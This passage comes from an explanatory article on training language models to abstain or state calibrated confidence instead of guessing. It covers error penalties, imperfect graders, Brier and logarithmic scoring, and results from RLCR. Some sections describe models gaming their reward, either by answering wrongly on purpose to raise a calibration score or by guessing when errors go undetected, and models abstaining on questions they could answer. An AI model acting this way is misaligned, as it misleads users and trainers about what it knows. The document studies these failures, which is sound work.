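On the harder puzzles, training first rewarded only checked answers, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. It then switched to payoffs with r/b = 1.39, which make pr/b 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs, the improved model never fell below 67% honest and finished between 78% and 82%. The original model, trained on the same payoffs from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered only to between 20% and 47% by the end.

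The collapsed models still seem able to tell true from false. Before training on the easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a conclusion followed from the rules. After ten collapses, they applied the same classifier without refitting it. Given one random puzzle whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion didn't, it still scored the first higher between 92% and 99% of the time.

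However, the scores had shifted, so the classifier's original cut-off now misclassified most of the false conclusions. The model still contained the information but no longer answered in line with it. At least on puzzles like these, this counts against the view that a model guesses confidently only because it has no internal sign of the truth.

### How released models answer

Outsiders can't repeat the training of a released model with a different reward, so studying such models can show only whether their behaviour fits the incentive account. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in two forms. One form was complete, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The other left out the essential name, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?"

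A careful person would ask which chief the question meant. The five models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of such cases, with similar rates for each model. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of the answers to the complete questions. The models pointed out the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

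Across both forms, 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might", ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedges were somewhat informative, since the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. But 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong, so a reader could hardly rely on an unhedged answer being correct.

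The 75.3% figure overstates how confident the models sounded, because Sadi and colleagues counted plain statements and words such as "likely" as unhedged. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic language such as "definitely". The models were also told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged qualifications.

Sadi and colleagues see the guessing as what accuracy-only scoring should produce. That explanation is reasonable for the choice between answering and asking, but less convincing for the missing hedges. A grader that checks only the final answer will usually give "probably the Apache" the same point as "the Apache", so a binary reward encourages answering but not sounding sure. The confident tone could come from elsewhere, such as the style of the training text, and the study doesn't test for causes.

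Sadi and colleagues also ran into the scoring problem themselves. Their two raters agreed closely, but both marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. On review, the researchers reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

The leading commercial models now know much more than those of a year ago, but some still guess very often. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on AA-Omniscience, where each wrong answer cancels a right one. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and left 12% without a full answer. Artificial Analysis later reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the first version of the benchmark with 67% right, which means it got about 24% wrong and left only about 9% without a full answer. It held back no more often than GPT-5, so its higher score came from knowing more.

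Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops the questions that had become too easy. The published scores are enough to estimate how the leading models divide their responses.

| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | No full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

*Percentages are rounded.*

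Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the list. But when it fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one about 70% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, Gemini 4 Carbon is better.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious, and only 4% of its failures are wrong answers. It isn't among the top three by net score, so it must have got at most about 48% of the questions right and left about half or more without a full answer. A user who can look things up elsewhere might prefer that caution to Fable 5.1's extra knowledge.

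These differences are too large to be an unavoidable result of how language models work, but they don't show that rewards caused them. Google and Anthropic train on different data with different methods, so a net score can't isolate the effect of a reward. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 leads the main index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but that score is even less informative because it combines AA-Omniscience with eight other tests.

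## How large the penalty for a wrong answer should be

Whether Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and the penalty a developer sets for errors in training should depend on it too. Suppose a wrong answer does the user H times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The penalty L should then equal H, because an answer with probability p of being correct is worth p − (1 − p)H to the user on average and earns the model an average reward of p − (1 − p)L. By the break-even formula, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if H is 1, 75% if H is 3, and 90% if H is 9.

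### Estimating the harm

H is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one, both measured relative to the model saying "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer saves the user a ten-minute search, while a wrong one leaves the user an hour worse off than doing the search. H is then 60/10 = 6, and the model should answer only when it is more than 86% sure. If the search took two minutes, H would be 30 and the threshold about 97%. The penalty for errors should therefore be heavier on questions that users can easily look up, because they lose little time when the model says "I don't know".

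*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives some illustrative ratios of reward to penalty. For brainstorming, a good idea might earn 8 points and a bad one lose 1, so an idea is worth offering at 11% confidence. For pushing new code, the paper suggests a penalty of 4 times the reward, and for deciding whether to operate on a patient, 8 times the reward. These penalties imply confidence thresholds of 80% and 89%.

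Users who ask the same question can also have different amounts at stake. If H is 1 for half of them and 9 for the other half, and the developer can't tell them apart, the best single penalty is the average, 5. The model will then not answer at 70% confidence, although an answer would have been worth 0.4 to each user whose H is 1.

### Errors that the grader misses

Setting L = H works only if the grader catches every error. Suppose it recognises a wrong answer with probability q, the detection rate, and otherwise gives it the full point. An answer then earns on average

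p + (1 − p)(1 − q − qL).

To keep the threshold at t, this must equal zero when p = t, which gives

L = (t/(1 − t) + 1 − q) / q.

For a confidence threshold of 75% and a grader that catches 80% of errors, the penalty L is (3 + 0.2)/0.8 = 4, compared with 3 for a perfect grader.

| Share of errors caught | Penalty that keeps the threshold at 75% | Threshold if the penalty stays at 3 |
|---|---|---|
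| 100% | 3 | 75% |
| 80% | 4 | 69% |
| 50% | 7 | 50% |
| 25% | 15 | 0% |
| 10% | 39 | 0% |

With a penalty of 3 and a grader that catches a quarter of errors, a wrong answer gains 1 point three times out of four and loses 3 points the other time. Its average reward is zero, the same as for not answering, so the model again loses nothing on average by guessing, even though the reward includes a penalty.

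Law enforcement has the same problem, since many offences go unpunished. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) analysed how much a government should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish those it convicts. A heavier punishment can make up for a lower chance of conviction. The usual rule of thumb is to divide the harm by the chance of punishment, so if one offender in four pays, the fine should be four times the harm. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use similar reasoning to argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

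For a grader that catches 80% of errors, the rule of thumb gives a penalty of 3/0.8 = 3.75. This is slightly too low, because the model also gets an undeserved point for each error the grader misses. Cancelling those points takes another 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which brings the penalty to 4.

The formula also assumes that the grader is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose it catches all errors about well-known subjects and 60% of those about obscure ones, for an average of 80%. A penalty of 4 then sets the threshold at 80% for well-known subjects and 67% for obscure ones. If the model learns to tell the two apart, it will be too cautious about well-known subjects and too bold about obscure ones, where users are least likely to notice errors.

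### Correct answers marked wrong

A fine can't usefully exceed what an offender can pay, but a model has no such limit, so a developer could in principle raise the penalty enough to offset even a very poor detection rate. The practical limit comes from correct answers that the grader marks wrong. If the grader does this to 5% of correct answers, then with a penalty of L, an answer that is certain to be correct earns 0.95 − 0.05L on average. This is negative when L is above 19, and the model should then never answer.

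The penalties in the table become too high long before that point. If 5% of correct answers are marked wrong, a penalty of 4 at an 80% detection rate raises the threshold from 75% to 80%. A penalty of 15 at a 25% detection rate raises it to 94%, and a penalty of 39 at a 10% detection rate stops the model from answering at all.

A developer who knows both of the grader's error rates can adjust the penalty to correct for them. If the grader catches 10% of errors and rejects 5% of correct answers, a penalty of 15 puts the confidence threshold for answering back at 75%. But an answer that is certain to be correct then earns only 0.2 points on average, and if the grader actually rejects 7% of correct answers, even that answer loses points on average. With a grader this poor, improving it is much safer than raising the penalty.

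Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that their grader for competition mathematics marked some answers wrong that differed from the reference answer only in notation, such as a different typesetting command for the same fraction. These answers made up about 1% of all responses, too few to matter much at the penalties they used. But they made up 10% of the apparent errors of a model trained without a penalty, and 21% for a model trained with a penalty of 5. As a model makes fewer real errors, the grader's mistakes account for a larger share of the answers it loses points for.

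### Telling the model the penalty

One way to handle different stakes is to state the scoring rule in the prompt, as many exams do. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric. They tested it on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of late 2025, adding a sentence to each question that stated the credit for abstaining. The credits were equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

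Each pair of numbers in the table gives a model's score without and then with the safeguard, in which the model answers twice and withholds the answer if the two disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
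| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check raised every score, including accuracy, which it had lowered when the prompt didn't mention scoring. This was partly because the check picked the better of the two answers, instead of withholding both, when the prompt said that abstaining would earn nothing.

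A penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the models aren't told about it, but telling them has a separate benefit because it lets them adjust without any check. Grok 4's unassisted score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5, the most reluctant of the four to guess, raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46 when told that wrong answers carried no penalty. The same model can therefore do well on accuracy and still hold back when errors are penalized.

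The models didn't decline to answer nearly often enough when the penalty was larger. With a penalty of 3, a model needs more than three correct answers for every wrong one to score above zero. Without the check, none of the four models scored above zero at a penalty of 3 or 9.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests that state one are less like ordinary use. A test could instead leave the stakes unstated and score each answer by the harm it would do. Overstating a lift's capacity, for example, is more dangerous than a small mistake in helping a student revise. Such a test would show whether a model can judge the stakes for itself, but the harms are hard to assess. The three categories Kalai and colleagues use also leave no room for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

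Older models responded even less to stated penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with penalties of up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none ever abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. But on GPQA, a set of harder science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 21% of questions at a penalty of 100, compared with 5% when the prompt mentioned no penalty.

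Models seem able to do the arithmetic that a penalty requires, but they often don't act on it when answering questions. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on GPQA with a rule that gave nothing for a correct answer and took away a point for a wrong one. The models could only lose points by answering, yet they refused just 6% to 42% of the questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a plain gamble, in which one of four boxes held a prize, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

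The models' written reasoning suggests why. In a sample of 100 responses to the gamble, the models worked out the expected value in 95, compared with 4 of 100 responses to the science questions. In the other 96, they relied on a loose impression of the risk. In one of these, the model put its confidence at 95% and still refused to answer because a mistake would lose it 8 points, although answering would have gained it 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

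### Training with different penalties

Because prompts have an uneven effect, Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward. Like Wei and colleagues, they gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", but they varied the penalty for errors. The results below are for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the two hardest levels of the MATH competition problems.

| Penalty in training | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
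|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The first point of penalty helped the most, nearly halving the errors while reducing correct answers by less than one per hundred problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced correct answers by 19 per hundred and errors by only about 2.5, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

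On the problems that the model trained with a penalty of 1 usually skipped, the model trained without a penalty got 34% right, compared with 88% on all problems. Since 34% is below the 50% threshold, skipping them was the right choice on average.

An approximate penalty was good enough when the stakes were moderate. When each error lost 5 points, the models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 all scored between 0.56 and 0.57 per problem, while the model trained without a penalty scored 0.34. Matching the training penalty to the scoring penalty mattered more when each error lost 10 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 then scored 0.39, compared with 0.23 for a penalty of 1 and −0.20 for no penalty. A developer who can only guess at H therefore risks little by training with a penalty of 1 or 2 instead of none.

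The same penalties had a much stronger effect on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which got only half of a set of medical questions right. With a penalty of 1, it answered 54% of them, and 59% of those answers were correct. With a penalty of 5, it answered 7% and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it answered almost none, which is reasonable because the threshold was 91% and the model was probably that reliable on at most a handful of questions.

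A large penalty can also make a model stop answering questions it could get right. On logic puzzles, the version of Qwen3-1.7B trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, above the 95% threshold that a penalty of 20 implies. Even with 20 points deducted for each error, it would have scored 0.56 per puzzle. But the version trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering entirely and scored zero. A developer therefore has to try several penalties and check how often the model still answers, as Mohamadi and colleagues recommend, even though in theory the right penalty depends only on the harm an error does and not on the model's ability.

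They also tried to train one model for all stakes by varying the penalty between problems and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest stated penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average penalty in its training. For now, a developer who serves users with very different stakes may do better with several models than with one model whose prompt states the penalty.

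In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical questions. They kept the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
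| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Qwen and Granite both abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. At a reward equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, Qwen still answered most questions, while Granite skipped more than three quarters of them. Small changes in the reward also had large effects on Granite, so a value that works for one model may not work for another.

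The individual figures are less reliable, because Jha and colleagues tested the models on only about 100 questions. Before this training, with "I don't know" as an option, Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong. After training with a penalty of 1, it got fewer right and just as many wrong, so it seems to have got worse by the reward it was trained on.

### Full marks for admitting ignorance

No finite penalty is equivalent to the reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which gives "I don't know" full marks and so has a threshold of 100%. It works as follows:

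1. The model answers a question or writes a longer text, such as a biography.
2. A program retrieves passages from web pages that the researchers have collected in advance for that prompt.
3. A second language model compares the whole response with those passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

An admission of ignorance contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1. A false statement also earns 1 if the passages don't cover its subject, so the checker misses some errors. With an ordinary penalty, missed errors would lower the confidence threshold for guessing. They don't lower it here, because a guess can never earn more than an admission of ignorance, however many errors the checker misses.

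The reward cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. Correct answers fell by only about 2 per hundred questions on PopQA and 5 on GPQA, so the change was worthwhile even if an error does much less harm than a correct answer does good. The model could still produce the answers it withheld, since its accuracy was about the same as before training when the prompt required a best guess.

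In biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims the model left out were false.

These good results depended on the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the model learned to write very short responses that contained few errors because they contained little information. The drift penalty is harder to set by reasoning about harm than an error penalty, because its strength isn't directly related to how much an error harms the user.

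### Negative marking in exams

Exams have penalized wrong answers for decades. VoxEU's *Precision versus bias* lists university entrance exams in Turkey and Finland, along with the American SAT, which dropped its penalty in 2016. Examiners often choose the penalty so that a blind guess earns nothing on average, which for a question with four options means losing a third of a point. Students then gain on average by answering whenever they are more than 25% confident. That threshold is sensible for measuring what a student knows, since nobody acts on the student's answers, but it would be far too low for a model whose users act on its answers.

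The exams show that penalties reduce guessing. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, analysed the Turkish exam and found that negative marking measures students' ability considerably more accurately. It also puts students who dislike risk at a disadvantage. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and a student is 35% sure of the best of four options. Answering gains 0.35 − 0.65/3 = 0.13 points on average, but the student will probably lose points, so a cautious one may leave the question blank.

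Karle, Engelmann and Peitz (2020), in *Student Performance and Loss Aversion*, measured students' loss aversion by offering them lotteries in class, then compared it with their answers in a multiple-choice exam three months later. More loss-averse students left more questions blank and did worse.

However, the effect on marks may be small. In the Turkish data, women and high-ability students were significantly more averse to risk, but this made little difference to their scores, and Akyol and colleagues favour negative marking. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports an experiment with more than 500 economics students in Spain, in which researchers randomly varied which questions carried a penalty. Risk aversion changed which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

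Risk aversion also affects whether a penalty for errors has the same effect as a credit for blanks. Espinosa and Gardeazabal show in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* that the usual versions of the two are equivalent only for students who care only about their average score. That condition is more realistic for a language model, since training usually aims to maximise average reward. When Kalai and colleagues replaced the stated credits with equivalent penalties in a small test, the models performed similarly.

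A model trained to maximise its average reward should answer whenever answering would gain points on average. The model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 left such questions blank, which was a failure of training rather than a sign of risk aversion.

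## Penalties that grow with the confidence a model states

A fixed penalty sets one confidence threshold for everyone, although users have different amounts at stake. A developer can instead have the model answer every question and state the probability that its answer is correct, then penalize errors more when the stated probability is higher. Users can then apply their own thresholds, such as relying only on answers with a stated confidence above 75%.

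### Scoring a stated probability

This works only if the model states its actual confidence, and a carelessly chosen score encourages exaggeration. Suppose a model that states confidence c scores c if its answer is correct and 1 − c if it is wrong. A model that is 60% sure scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average if it reports 60%, but 0.6 on average if it claims to be certain.

Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a higher expected score than the true belief. A common example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Written as a reward, it is

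1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score is

p(1 − (1 − c)²) + (1 − p)(1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence. It is zero when c equals p and lowers the score otherwise, so a model scores best on average by stating its true confidence. A model that is 60% confident but states 95% loses 0.35², or about 0.12 points, on average.

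The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a correct answer scores ln(c) and a wrong one scores ln(1 − c).

| Stated confidence | Brier: correct | Brier: wrong | Logarithmic: correct | Logarithmic: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| 95% | 0.998 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
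| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unlimited loss |

Under the Brier score, a model that raises its stated confidence from 75% to 95% gains 0.06 points if its answer is correct and loses 0.34 if it is wrong.

### Honesty without fines

The Brier score never falls below zero, so a principal can use it with an agent who has limited liability. If she paid a penniless forecaster the score in pounds, he would do best by reporting his true beliefs, and he would never owe her anything. The binary reward also never falls below zero, but it is zero for every error, regardless of confidence. Under the Brier score, he would receive £0.75 for an error at 50% confidence and £0.10 for one at 95%, so being more confident in a wrong answer would reduce his payment.

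This arrangement is expensive for a human principal, because a forecaster who knows nothing can collect 75 pence per forecast by always saying 50%. A developer who awards points instead of money doesn't have this problem.

The logarithmic score doesn't fit limited liability, because no constant added to it can rule out negative payments. The principal can fix this by restricting the confidence a model may report. If reports must lie between 1/203 and 202/203 (about 0.5% and 99.5%), the largest possible loss is about 5.3 points, and adding that amount to every score removes the negative payments.

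The logarithmic score's unlimited loss is useful when stakes are very high. An answer with a 99.9% chance of being correct is one-tenth as likely to be wrong as one with a 99% chance. But overstating 99% confidence as 99.9% adds only 0.00008 points to the average loss under the Brier score, compared with 0.014 under the logarithmic score. The Brier score therefore gives a model little incentive to distinguish between the two.

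### What a bounded score gives up

An honest forecaster may still not bother to do research. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) asked how strongly a score between 0 and 1 can encourage it. Their forecaster starts with a belief that the principal also knows, and can learn more with effort. He will do the research only if the expected gain in his score outweighs the effort. Without an upper limit on the score, the principal could make the incentive as strong as she liked by scaling up every score.

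Li and colleagues prove that, with the limit, research can raise the expected score by at most 0.5. The gain reaches 0.5 when the forecaster starts at 50% and research reveals the truth for certain. The Brier score provides half that incentive, because the same research raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1.

The Brier score does much worse when research reveals little. Li and colleagues became interested in the problem through peer grading, in which students mark each other's work and are scored on how close they come to the teacher's marks. Suppose half the essays deserve 70% and half deserve 90%. A student who gives every essay 80% without reading any of them scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 under the quadratic rule, the general form of the Brier score. Reading every essay carefully can add only 0.01.

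The best rule for encouraging research makes the student choose whether the true mark is above or below the expected 80%. The score then depends on how far the true mark lies on the chosen side. In this example, careful reading raises the expected score by about 0.06, six times as much as under the quadratic rule.

For questions with right and wrong answers, one version of this optimal rule is a fixed penalty whose break-even confidence equals the forecaster's starting belief. So a fixed penalty can give a model a stronger incentive to check its work than a Brier score with the same range. But it gives the model no reason to reveal whether it is 80% or 99% sure, and it works best only if the developer knows the model's starting confidence.

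If the principal doesn't know the starting belief, the quadratic rule is a more reasonable choice. Li and colleagues prove only that its worst-case incentive is within a factor of 32 of the best that any single rule can guarantee. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each optimal for encouraging research under different assumptions about what the forecaster might learn. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* removes the upper limit on payments, keeps the floor at zero, and looks for the lowest payments that get the research done.

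A developer can multiply points freely, so the upper limit on the penalty matters less in training than it does with money. But multiplying the Brier score without also increasing the reward for correct answers can cause a different problem.

### Adding a reward for correctness

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model chooses the outcome it is predicting, so it can raise its Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Suppose its best answer to a question about a date has a 60% chance of being correct. Giving that answer with 60% confidence scores 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76 on average, while giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence always scores 1.

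Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove this incentive by adding a point for a correct answer. Leaving out the constant, their reward is

y − (y − c)².

When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence. The 60% answer now has an expected reward of 0.36, and "banana" has an expected reward of 0. The lowest possible reward is −1, so adding 1 to every reward makes the minimum zero again without changing the incentives.

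This reward discourages bluffing without rewarding a model for declining to answer. On average, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday gains less than a hundred-thousandth of a point if it honestly states a confidence of 1/365, and loses about 0.99 points if it claims to be certain.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging fixed penalties gives the same formula. The average is over a set of tests, one for every threshold t between 0 and 1, which each give 2(1 − t) for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −2t for an error. A model that states 75% confidence counts as answering in every test with a threshold below 75% and abstaining in the rest. Its average score is 0.94 if its answer is correct and −0.56 if it is wrong, the same as under the formula of Damani and colleagues. Because the average covers every threshold,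 the developer doesn't have to pick one in advance.

The reward for correctness must outweigh what a model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward must be at least as large as the biggest difference between the scores for a wrong and a correct answer at the same stated confidence. That difference is at most 1 for the Brier score, but it has no limit for the logarithmic score, so no finite reward is enough with the logarithmic score.

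Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculated when a model earns more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. If the reward combines one point for a correct answer with the logarithmic score, this happens whenever the model's best answer is less than about 65% likely to be correct. The threshold is 50% if the developer uses twice the Brier score instead. They then trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, with each reward. The table gives its accuracy on questions about a set of supplied paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed.

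| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier score cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the model's best answer is more often below the threshold. Some of the models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The smaller logarithmic reward did not reduce accuracy, as expected, because it makes deliberate errors worthwhile only when the best answer has almost no chance of being correct.

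The damage also depends on the questions. Doubling the Brier score hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another, so a developer who tried this reward only on the first set would not have seen the damage.

### Results against the binary reward

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets, once with a binary reward and once with RLCR on each. The first dataset was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The second dataset was 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The RLCR models wrote out their reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong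 with the answer, and then a confidence.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.10 means the two differed by ten percentage points on average.

| Training and test questions | Binary: correct | RLCR: correct | Binary: calibration error | RLCR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
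| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The binary model had a calibration error of 0.37. It was wrong 37% of the time, so claiming 100% confidence in every answer would have produced the same calibration error. It stated at least 90% confidence in almost every answer.

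The binary model had no training in stating its confidence, so it was easy to beat. A second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the binary model's answers were correct, reduced the error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics. On mathematics, it also separated correct answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did. However, RLCR needs only one model and did somewhat better than the pair on the other question sets.

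Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to discuss its doubts. When Damani and colleagues asked the binary model for the same discussion, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the discussion, the RLCR model still had an error of 0.09. The gain varied between models. RLCR reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

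Several papers try to improve on this reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that updates that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration, and separates the two in training. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines correctness and the Brier score with rewards for coverage at chosen levels of risk. Removing the Brier score made little difference or even helped, so it may not be essential once other rewards depend on the stated confidence.

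### Unfamiliar questions

The averages for other question sets hide large differences. These are the results for the models trained on HotpotQA:

| Test | RLCR: correct | Binary: calibration error | RLCR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
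| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 |

The RLCR model was much too confident on SimpleQA and not confident enough on CommonsenseQA. The binary model looks better on CommonsenseQA only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence for every answer and the questions were easy.

RLCR's confidence on SimpleQA was still a large improvement. One question was who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The binary model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence, and wrote that the person was not well known in the field. A user with a 75% threshold would have ignored its answer. However, across pairs of one correct and one wrong SimpleQA answer, the RLCR model's confidence was higher for the correct answer only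 about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Raising the threshold therefore wouldn't filter out errors very well.

Later methods have had similar trouble. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a trained model's results on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper attributes this gap to the confidence levels the model tended to state before reinforcement learning. Training can reinforce a report of 30% confidence only if the model sometimes makes one, just as it can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it. An extra round of training beforehand to change those initial levels improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods tested.

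Using a separate program to estimate confidence doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that these estimators could improve calibration on familiar questions, but the gains often didn't carry over to programming and factual questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. Training on mathematics this way improved calibration on GPQA and TriviaQA, but the paper treats SimpleQA separately as a more extreme case and still describes calibration on unfamiliar questions as challenging.

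## How training can defeat a penalty

A penalty that would work for a rational agent can still fail in training, as it did when Mohamadi and colleagues' small model stopped answering logic puzzles altogether. Training changes the model in small steps, each based on a few recent responses, and these steps can lead to a policy that isn't the best one under the payoffs.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Xujun Che, Yuchen Yuan and colleagues analyse how training can defeat a penalty. A model can start abstaining even on questions it could answer, and a common step in GRPO can remove the effect of the penalty's size.

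### Falling silent

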